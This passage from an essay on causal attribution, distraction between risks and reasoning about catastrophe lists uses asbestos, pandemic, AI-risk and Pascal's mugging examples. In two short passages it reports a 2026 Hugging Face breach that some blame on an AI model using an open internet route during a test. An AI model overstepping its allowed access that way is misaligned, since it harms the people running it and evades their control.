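Their sum is above 1 exactly when R is greater than A + S. In 1979 it was far greater, at 602 against 181.

Pooled results from other studies show a smaller gap. Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015) combined 17 studies in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*. Ten were case-control studies, which compared the past exposures of people with and without lung cancer. Compared with people who had neither exposure, the odds of the disease were 1.70 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos, 5.65 times for those who only smoked and 8.70 times for those with both exposures. If we treat those odds as risks, which is reasonable for an uncommon disease, the shares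 are about 35% for asbestos and 80% for smoking. The seven cohort studies, which followed people over time, found risks 2.72, 6.42 and 8.90 times as high, so the shares are about 28% and 69%, just under 100% in total.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly the two exposures interact. The review that discusses the 1979 study favours a multiplicative model, in which asbestos multiplies a smoker's already high risk by roughly the same factor as a non-smoker's. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reaches the opposite conclusion from data on other groups of workers. The dispute has limited bearing on whether to control asbestos, because even on the lowest of these figures, removing it would prevent more than a quarter of lung cancers among smokers who worked with it.

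All these percentages describe what would have happened if people had never been exposed, but a man who quits smoking at sixty keeps some of the risk. They also describe groups, so a doctor can't use a share of 80% to tell which individual deaths asbestos caused.

Companies have nevertheless asked courts to treat causes as competing explanations. When two New York teenagers sued McDonald's over their obesity in 2002, the company argued successfully that the teenagers needed to rule out the other possible causes. An insulation worker who smoked and developed lung cancer could never pass such a test, even though most lung cancer deaths among such men would not have happened without asbestos. According to the same medical review, some civil courts have required far less in cases of occupational lung cancer, accepting a 10% increase in risk, or an attributable share of about 9%, as a sign that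 an exposure materially contributed.

Petticrew's team found that companies often describe their product's contribution to a problem as minor. That can be misleading, because a small increase in the risk of a common disease can add more cases than a large increase in the risk of a rare one. In the review's example, among 100,000 people, an exposure that triples the risk of a disease with one case a year adds two cases, while an exposure that raises the risk of lung cancer by only 10%, from a background of 70 cases a year, adds seven.

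### Explaining away

Evidence for one cause sometimes counts against another. Suppose a barn burns down, and only a short circuit or a lightning strike could have started the fire. Each has a 10% chance of happening in any year, independently of the other, and either would certainly burn the barn down.

Before the fire, the chance of a short circuit that year was 10%. The chance of a fire was:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

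Once the owner sees the ashes, the probability that the wiring shorted rises to:

0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 53%

Then a neighbour produces a video of lightning striking the roof. The lightning fully accounts for the fire, so the fire is no longer a reason to suspect the wiring, and the probability drops back to 10%. Statisticians call this drop *explaining away*. The probability doesn't fall to zero, because the wiring might also have shorted that year.

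Suppose a second barn, still standing, has the same wiring. A forecast of more storms raises its chance of being struck by lightning over the coming year from 10% to 20%. The chance of a short circuit is still 10%, so the chance of a fire from either cause rises from 19% to 28%. The extra lightning slightly reduces what the owner would gain by fixing the wiring, since a barn can only burn down once, but it doesn't make the wiring safer.

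People who answer one warning about the future with another seem to confuse these two cases. Showing that an engineered pandemic is more likely than we thought doesn't make nuclear war less likely, because the two aren't rival explanations of a past event. If the dangers were connected, the evidence could bear on both, but it might well raise our estimates of both, for example if a war made someone more likely to release a pathogen.

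Explaining away can legitimately affect a forecast that depends on the past event. If the owner of the second barn suspected this type of wiring only because the first barn burned, the video of the lightning should reassure them. It should do little to reassure an owner whose electrician has found bare wires.

The 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which some people blamed on OpenAI's poor security and others on the model, is more like asbestos and smoking. If the breach required both an open route to the internet and a model that used it, then either better security or a model that didn't use the route would have prevented it.

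O'Connor and Freeborn use a similar calculation to show how accurate research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Their reader sees an 80% chance that a population drinks a lot of sugary drinks and an 80% chance that it gets little exercise. The chance of rising obesity is 90% if both are true, 80% if only one is, and 10% if neither is. The reader therefore puts the overall chance at about 84%.

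New research convinces the reader that lack of exercise matters more than they thought. They now put the chance of rising obesity at 90% with lack of exercise alone and 95% with both lack of exercise and sugary drinks. But they haven't changed their view of how common either habit is, or of how likely obesity is to rise overall. To keep that overall chance at 84%, they have to lower their estimate from 80% to 50% for the chance that sugary drinks alone would cause the rise, even though the research was accurate and didn't cover sugary drinks.

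This is a good explanation of why a company might want to fund sound research on a rival cause. But it assumes that readers hold the total fixed and have no better information about the product. A study of people who exercise equally but drink different amounts of soda would measure soda's effect directly, so readers would no longer have to infer it from what the rival cause doesn't explain.

### Experiments on deflection and unwelcome remedies

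Maani and colleagues ran five online trials to test whether industry messages affect what people believe about smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, alcohol in pregnancy, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels and climate change. They randomly assigned 3,284 people to read a message from an industry-sponsored source and 3,297 to read one from an independent source, with the names removed. They then asked participants how certain they were that the product increased the risk.

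Across the five trials, the odds of being unsure whether the product was harmful, or certain that it was harmless, were 1.6 times as high among people who had read an industry message as among those who had read an independent one (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). If 15 in 100 readers of the independent messages were unsure or wrong, that ratio would mean about 22 in 100 readers of the industry messages were too. The ratio was 2.24 among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject and 1.28 among those who considered themselves very knowledgeable.

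The main weakness is that the messages differed in more than whether they named other causes. *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), a hostile blog post, goes through the pairs and makes some fair points. In one pair, the independent message was "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." That classification reflects how strong the evidence is that alcohol causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, and processed meat is in the same group. The industry-sponsored message listed several real risk factors for breast cancer, such as age and family history, and also mentioned alcohol. The blogger adds that the National Health Service's page on breast cancer had a similar list, with alcohol near the bottom.

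Other industry messages did more than name rival causes. One flatly stated that nobody had shown that moderate drinking causes breast cancer. Another, from Australia, emphasized uncertainty about drinking in pregnancy but still advised women not to drink at all. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of denial, doubt and alternative causes. A cleaner test would give all participants the same plain statement about the product and give half of them a list of other causes as well.

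The trials also compared the two kinds of message only with each other, without a group that saw no message. So some of the gap may exist because the independent messages taught people something, rather than because the industry ones confused them. Even so, it is worrying that people who look up a health risk may end up less certain of it if they land on an industry-funded site.

Deflection can also start with the listener. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published four studies of what they called *solution aversion*, the tendency to deny a problem because its solution is unwelcome. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures and a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation. The proposed solution made no such difference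 among Democrats.

In another of the studies, on violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control played the problem down when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

A gap of 33 percentage points is large, especially since the choice of remedy has no effect on the climate. But the Republicans may not all have been fooling themselves. A reader who sees a forecast paired with a call for regulation may suspect that an activist wrote it and reasonably trust it less. The experiments measured whether people accepted a problem, so they don't directly show that people name a rival danger to avoid an unwelcome remedy. But naming one would be a natural next step for someone who has already decided against the remedy.

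For a person giving a warning, it helps to ask about the danger and the remedy separately. Someone who objects to a proposed law on AI or sugar may agree that the danger is real once they see that agreeing doesn't commit them to supporting the law.

### When naming another cause helps

Scientists have to look for other causes because the first one they suspect may not cause the harm. They usually look for a *confounder*, a factor that is linked to the suspected cause and independently affects the harm.

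Imagine that 64 in 1,000 coffee drinkers get lung cancer and only 28 in 1,000 other people do. Coffee looks dangerous. But suppose 60% of the coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 20% of the others, and that lung cancer strikes 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers whether or not they drink coffee. Smoking then accounts for the whole difference:

- coffee drinkers: 600 × 10% + 400 × 1% = 64
- others: 200 × 10% + 800 × 1% = 28

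Here the person who says "it's really the smoking" is right, and giving up coffee to avoid cancer would not help.

We can check a claim like this by comparing people who are alike in the other factor. Comparing smokers only with other smokers removes the coffee effect but not the asbestos effect. In the 1979 figures, asbestos raised the death rate from 11 to 58 among men who had never smoked, so smoking can't be the reason. Smoking raised it from 11 to 123 among men who had not worked with asbestos.

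Tobacco companies proposed a confounder of their own. Philip Morris records quoted by Lim's team describe smokers as taller, heavier, more extroverted and more rebellious as children, and suggest that they may be people who would die younger anyway. This was a reasonable hypothesis, and scientists could test it. If this fully explained their earlier deaths, quitting would not improve a smoker's health, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rates of lung cancer among people who quit. The companies were wrong to keep raising the possibility after the evidence had gone against it.

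When someone names another cause, it is probably fair to ask whether they think it replaces the first or adds to it. If it replaces the first, the first should have no effect once we account for the other, and they can say which study would show that. If it adds to the first, we have two causes to fix.

The second cause may be well worth knowing about. Ngamwong and colleagues recommend that regulators take smoking into account when setting workplace asbestos limits. By the 1979 figures, never smoking would have prevented 112 deaths per 100,000 a year among men who didn't work with asbestos and 544 among men who did. A doctor therefore has an excellent reason to bring up cigarettes with an insulation worker, but the employer still has to deal with the asbestos.

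## Whether concern about one danger takes attention from another

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that concern about one danger reduces concern or action about another. For example, a doctor might fear that warning an insulation worker about cigarettes will make the worker think less about asbestos.

Whether concern about one danger comes at the expense of another depends on which resource is supposed to be scarce. It could be people's capacity for worry, the attention of the press and public, politicians' time, or money. These can change independently. A voter may worry about climate change as much as ever in a month when newspapers hardly mention it, and a legislature may still pass a climate law that month. Evidence that one of these resources is scarce is therefore only weak evidence that the others are.

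### Worry and attention during COVID-19

The psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, contrast this with the rival idea of *affect generalization*, in which worry about one threat spreads to others. They trace that idea to a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky.

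For years there was little direct evidence for the finite pool of worry. The first experiment, in 2004, involved 14 farmers, too few to settle much. Those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate, and less about risks such as political uncertainty, than those who saw only past weather. Polls found that the share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the economy collapsed, but changing messages from politicians might also explain the drop.

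COVID-19 allowed a better test because it gave people an enormous new worry within weeks. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, followed people in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. Weber was one of the researchers, and the result counted against her own hypothesis.

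The effects in the surveys were tiny. An earlier version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, used 15,271 responses from Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York. A thousandfold rise in daily cases went with a rise of less than a tenth of a point in worry about climate change, and an equally small fall in how much people thought about it. In the same regression, climate worry fell by about 0.001 points a day regardless of case numbers. Over the nine months of the survey, that adds up to between 0.1 and 0.4 points, which is more than the rise linked to cases. The pandemic as a whole is one of many possible causes of this decline, so the finding that worry held up is most secure for rises and falls in case numbers.

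A British survey gives better evidence about the longer period, because it questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports little sign that respondents' concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents also rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022). On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. Stony Brook Medicine's announcement, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), goes further than the data. The researchers had nearly 19 million tweets, but tweets only show what people chose to post,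 and a person can be as worried about the climate as before and post about hospitals instead.

That explains the smaller number of tweets, but not why the remaining ones were calmer. The mix of people posting may have changed. Suppose that on an ordinary day 50 frightened people and 50 calm ones tweet about climate change. During a surge in cases, 20 of the frightened people and 40 of the calm ones still do. The frightened share falls from 50% to 33%, although nobody has become less afraid. We don't know whether this happened, but it would make the tweets consistent with the surveys.

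A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), analysed nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and controlled for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage and the 2020 election. It again found less fear and anxiety in tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, so even on the less favourable measure, the displacement seems to have been partly temporary.

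Public attention fell much more than the surveys alone suggest. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires, and then fell again.

A long loss of attention might eventually reduce worry as well. University of Colorado Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which directing people's attention to a hazard a few times, for a few seconds, made it seem more threatening. It also cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans naming climate change as the country's most important problem fell from 5% to 2%. But respondents had to choose one problem, so anyone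 who switched to the virus had to stop naming climate change, however worried about it they still were.

Ekinci and Van Lange tried to create the effect experimentally. In May 2021 they had 402 people in Britain read about either the pandemic or the history of doors. The pandemic text made people more anxious but had no effect on their willingness to act for the environment. A second experiment found the same for willingness to help refugees. The main tests gave little support to either theory, though people who felt closer to the pandemic were somewhat more inclined to act, which fits the idea that worry about one danger spreads to others.

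*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't show that the war caused the extra worry, since an anxious person might give high answers to both questions, and the researchers had no survey from before the invasion.

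### Worries that help each other

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu listed several harms AI was already causing and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the harm AI does today is not evidence against a later danger. Some readers defended Acemoglu by arguing that public interest in AI is limited, so attention to superintelligence is taken from unemployment and autonomous weapons.

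Alexander answered them in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, on Astral Codex Ten, by applying their argument to other subjects. He asked whether we should stop worrying about nuclear war because there is a civil war in Ethiopia, or stop preparing for pandemics because people are dying of pneumonia now. He thought hardly anyone would argue this, even though each example closely matches the AI case in comparing a large, speculative danger with a smaller, obvious one.

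To explain this, he borrowed the terms *complements* and *substitutes* from economics. Two worries are complements if more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Worries about police brutality and about police faking evidence are complements, like the police incompetence and corruption in Byrnes's example. Worries about obstruction in Congress and about new COVID variants in poor countries are too unrelated to be either, and they compete for newspaper columns only to a negligible degree.

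The complaint about AI is right only if its near-term and long-term risks are related closely enough to compete for attention, but not so closely that concern about one increases concern about the other. Alexander couldn't think of a convincing second example of such a pair.

The pandemic data support part of this. Sisco and colleagues also collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and found that attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, while attention to climate change and terrorism fell. Lockdowns put people out of work, so it makes sense that attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to the virus. But the fall in attention to climate change is a problem for Alexander's claim that unrelated worries don't displace each other. That may be true only until one worry is big enough to dominate the news.

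He also exaggerates how rarely people argue this way. Richards and his co-authors, for example, argued that a major effort to deflect asteroids would take resources from work on climate change.

The long-term and near-term risks of AI at least share a subject. A reader who has just learned that a system can behave in ways its makers didn't intend may find it easier to believe that a hiring program is biased. An experiment can measure whether that happens.

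### Experiments with headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in content.

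Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The first study asked about AI's *capability* to cause each one. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed two things, so the second study asked separately about each outcome's *likelihood* over the next ten years and its *impact* if it occurred. The third study used all three questions.

These are the effects of the existential headlines:

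| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
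| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would appear significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, although this result is uncertain on the ten-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the table's seven changes in those ratings are increases and one is a decrease, but only one of the increases is statistically significant after adjustment.

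The fall in Study 2 is a reason to doubt that the question is closed. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, and the result narrowly missed the significance threshold. Study 3, which was larger, found a small rise instead. A plain average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect even if it were real. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction is a fairer summary than their title, which flatly denies it.

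The experiments have other limits. People gave their answers after reading five headlines, so the results don't show what years of such headlines would do. People also rated each harm separately, so they could say they were very worried about all of them. An editor who runs a story about extinction, however, may have to drop one about bias. And ratings on a website don't measure effects on laws, budgets or career choices.

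### Laws, budgets and careers

Talk of extinction could crowd other AI risks out of the news only if it got a lot of coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of media in 27 countries, found that existential risk was a small part of the coverage of AI's dangers. The study predates the warnings of September 2026, and the share may well be larger now.

On politics, Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on Grunewald (2023), who analyzed what happened after extinction became a prominent topic that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The best evidence that concern about extinction did take attention from present harms was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered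 subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. That explanation is reasonable, but the ministers still spent most of those sessions on one kind of risk.

Grunewald also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $110,000 a year, and a new grant in August 2023 was worth about $440,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they cover only a few months, and foundations can take longer to change their priorities. Grunewald thought each piece of evidence was weak on its own, and came to think that people would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

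The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but later said he had been wrong. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

More recent evidence is mostly descriptive. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) classified 684 proposed and adopted federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents often covered security, robustness and failures of governance, but rarely environmental damage or the devaluation of human work. This fits a complaint by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that influential policy agendas leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". But the documents also rarely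 covered the fairly speculative risks of many AI systems interacting. If something is drawing attention away from present harms in Washington, national security seems at least as likely a cause as extinction, since it was among the sectors with the most coverage. The study can't settle this, because it doesn't show what officials would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Support for policies may be easier to weaken than worry. In the pandemic surveys, people who worried more about COVID-19 also supported climate policies more in all three countries. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a large European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policy, and a German one in which the war in Ukraine made no difference. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because the surveys only compared people with different levels of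 worry, but their results conflict.

The nearest thing to evidence about careers is a count of research papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 6,442 relevant papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Neither field has displaced the other, and a safety researcher who gave up the subject would not obviously move to ethics. But the fields are less separate than that percentage suggests, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both. The figures also leave out students who might have chosen one field if the other hadn't existed.

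A trade-off is easiest to imagine with money. Alexander recalls an article which argued that funders should pay for social support for disabled people instead of research into cures. That argument made sense to him because some charities and agencies have money set aside for disability and must decide how to divide it. He thought AI was different because much of the money for long-term AI risk in 2021 came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which would probably have spent it on preventing nuclear war or pandemics otherwise. Telling such donors to forget about superintelligence would have done little to help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

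His point depends on who is paying, and the funding of AI research has received little study. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a paper on the split between the two camps, leaves the influence of funders as an open question. A ministry with a single budget for AI risks would be much more like the disability charity, because a grant for work on one risk could easily come out of the money for another.

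## Why a long list of unlikely catastrophes does not set priorities

A ministry with one budget for many dangers would probably start by listing them, and the list would soon be long. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that scientists keep finding new ways for the world to end. In an essay adapted from the book, he mentions swarms of nanobots, AI that uses people as raw material, teenagers who make a genocidal virus at home, and a particle collider that produces a black hole and destroys the Earth.

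A list like this does not show that any of the disasters on it is urgent, though some people feel that with so many, at least one must be. Others point out that prophets have announced the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but that does not mean we can safely ignore every disaster on the list.

### Adding up a hundred scenarios

Suppose a list contains 100 scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this century, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that at least one happens is:

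1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995%

One hundred scenarios with a 1 in 10,000 chance each add up to a risk of about 1%, or an expected loss of 80 million lives in a population of eight billion, which is too much to ignore. But someone who spends a career on one scenario is working on a 1 in 10,000 risk, and the other 99 don't make that work more valuable. The ministry can't use the total to choose a scenario, or to judge whether it can do anything about any of them.

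If somebody now thinks of a 101st scenario, the total rises to 1.005%. The probability of every other scenario stays the same.

The total also depends on how much the scenarios overlap. If one rare event would cause all 100, and nothing else could cause any of them, the chance of at least one would be 1 in 10,000 rather than 1%. Real lists often count the same disaster twice. For example, a nuclear war started by an AI error could appear under both "nuclear war" and "AI".

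Real dangers also differ enormously in size. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets. Adding another hundred dangers the size of the asteroid risk would raise the total by about 0.01 percentage points, so the length of a list is a very poor guide to its total danger.

The ministry also cannot drop every entry below some cutoff, because the result would depend on how it divided the risks into entries. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000. A 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic pandemic stays on the list. If an official splits that entry into 20 pathogens at 1 in 2,000 each, the ministry would ignore all of them, even though the total risk is the same.

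### Pinker's objection

Pinker considers climate change and nuclear war real and far from solved, and he asks people to rank threats and work on them. He objects to listing those two alongside exotic scenarios with tiny or unknown probabilities, because he thinks this makes the real dangers feel less urgent. He also argues that a probability such as 0.001 for an unprecedented event mostly reflects how confident the person giving it feels.

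He adds that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 President Bush justified invading Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. These are good examples, and they support demanding strong evidence before starting a war, but much less evidence should be enough to justify a few months of research.

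Pinker's main example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and computer scientists warned that these programs would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion fixing them. Very little went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had hardly prepared. The philosopher Émile Torres replied in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* that the *New York Times* article Pinker cites for this story also found legitimate concerns behind the hype. Comparing places that prepared with places that didn't is the right test, and it seems to favour Pinker, although the unprepared may have benefited from repairs others made to shared software.

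Torres makes a stronger point about the long record of failed prophecies. Nobody would be alive to record that a prediction of extinction had come true, so any surviving civilization will find that all such predictions have failed, however dangerous its situation. Torres also objects to grouping ancient seers with modern scientists, because they had completely different reasons for their warnings.

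Even a very poor record would not justify ignoring the whole list. If only one in a thousand scientific warnings of extinction were correct, each new one would still imply an expected loss of eight million lives before anyone checked it, which is a good reason to investigate the warning but not to believe it.

Pinker compares extinction by AI to the Y2K bug. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he called the threat "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. That description of the researchers is out of date. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (late 2023) cites a recent survey in which the median researcher gave a 5–10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The technology has changed too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes huge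 advances within a single year in what AI can do unaided, in hacking and in speeding up AI research.

Pinker also argues that intelligence need not come with a desire to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The first argument is plausible but doesn't rule out an AI that causes harm while pursuing some other goal. Pinker considers that case too, and relies on testing to prevent it. But the breach at Hugging Face in 2026 happened during a test, so relying on testing looks less safe than it did in 2018.

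### Why lists grow and why detail misleads

A catastrophe that takes a minute to think up can take years to rule out. In 1999, press reports suggested that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director had to assemble a committee of physicists to respond, and other physicists were still correcting the committee's answers years later. Since adding a catastrophe to a list takes so much less work than removing one, we should expect lists to grow even if the world isn't getting more dangerous.

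Adding details can also make a scenario more convincing, although each detail makes it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical answers were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake. But every flood in California is also a flood in North America, so the earthquake version can't be more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The earthquake helped students picture how the disaster might happen, and they seem to have relied on that picture when estimating the probability.

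The collider scare shows how many details a doomsday story may need. The feared object was a *strangelet*, a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five conditions for disaster:

- Stable strange matter exists.
- Some strangelets with a negative charge are stable enough to last.
- The collider could produce one.
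- It would survive the collisions that slowed it down.
- It would fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Kent reports that physicists generally find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if those three were true. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three has a 1 in 100 chance, given the ones before it, and each of the last two has a 1 in 2 chance. The chance of all five is then 1 in 4 million. Someone who finds every step easy to imagine might guess a far higher chance. We can also guess too low if we multiply the chances as though the conditions were independent when one makes the next much more likely.

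Dividing a category into parts can also raise people's estimates. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking students what share of deaths in the United States had various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave an average estimate of 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

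Psychologists call this effect *unpacking*. More than 90% of American deaths were natural, so listing specific causes made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths but less accurate for accidents and murder. Pinker is right that people who can imagine more disasters expect more of them, but that doesn't show their new estimate is too high.

A short list can mislead too. In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people used a diagram of possible faults to estimate how often each would keep a car from starting. When the researchers removed several major faults from the diagram, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14% because people largely forgot the faults they couldn't see. An expert who listed the threats to humanity in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, since nobody had yet discovered fission.

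### Pascal's mugging and the many gods

In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version without infinities, called *Pascal's mugging*. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something worth far more.

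Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises him a hundred quadrillion extra days of happy life, Pascal's expected gain from handing over his wallet is 100 days. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more.

Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers disagree about why. A natural answer is that he should become more sceptical as the promises grow. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Pascal could also limit how much any outcome counts, or ignore probabilities below some cutoff, though a cutoff has the same problem as the ministry's divided list.

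Richards and colleagues compare concern about AI with Pascal's wager. They point out that someone who really accepted the wager would want to stop all AI research at once, or even bomb data centres, and they suspect most AI researchers would refuse. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says extinction must come first however unlikely it is. But a person can take the danger seriously and still refuse to bomb data centres, because that would kill people and might well start a war.

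Price's simpler reply is that the mugging depends on a tiny probability, while the probabilities people give for AI are far larger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99% or more. It also says there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that some people count the collapse of civilization or a loss of control as "doom" while others mean extinction. These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but they don't justify lowering an estimate of 10% to one in a quadrillion.

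A useful check is to make the stakes a thousand times smaller and see whether the danger still matters. A 1% chance of killing eight million people, rather than all eight billion, is still an expected loss of 80,000 lives, and most governments would work hard to prevent that. The mugger's offer becomes worthless when it is reduced by the same factor.

The *many-gods objection* to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible. One god might reward believers, and another might punish them and reward honest doubters. If the two are equally likely and offer equally large rewards, the wager's reasons for and against believing cancel out.

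*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance and the possibility of catastrophe gives us no reason to avoid dropping it.

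The risks of acting and not acting cancel out only if they are almost equal. If running an experiment has a 2 in a million chance of killing everyone and cancelling it has a 1 in a million chance, running it still adds 8,000 expected deaths. Physicists had described a way, however unlikely, for a collider to destroy the Earth, and nobody had described a comparable way for an unused collider to do so, so the risks did not cancel out.

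Sometimes there are dangers on both sides. Pinker argues that technology is our best protection against natural catastrophes, so delaying AI might leave us exposed to them for longer. On Ord's figures, though, ten years of exposure to natural pandemics carries an existential risk of only about 1 in 100,000. If a ten-year delay reduced the existential risk from AI by even 1 in 1,000, that reduction would be a hundred times as large. A delay might also allow other dangers to grow, or hold back medicines that would have saved lives. We need to estimate those harms too, and can't assume that they cancel the benefit of delay just because they count against it.

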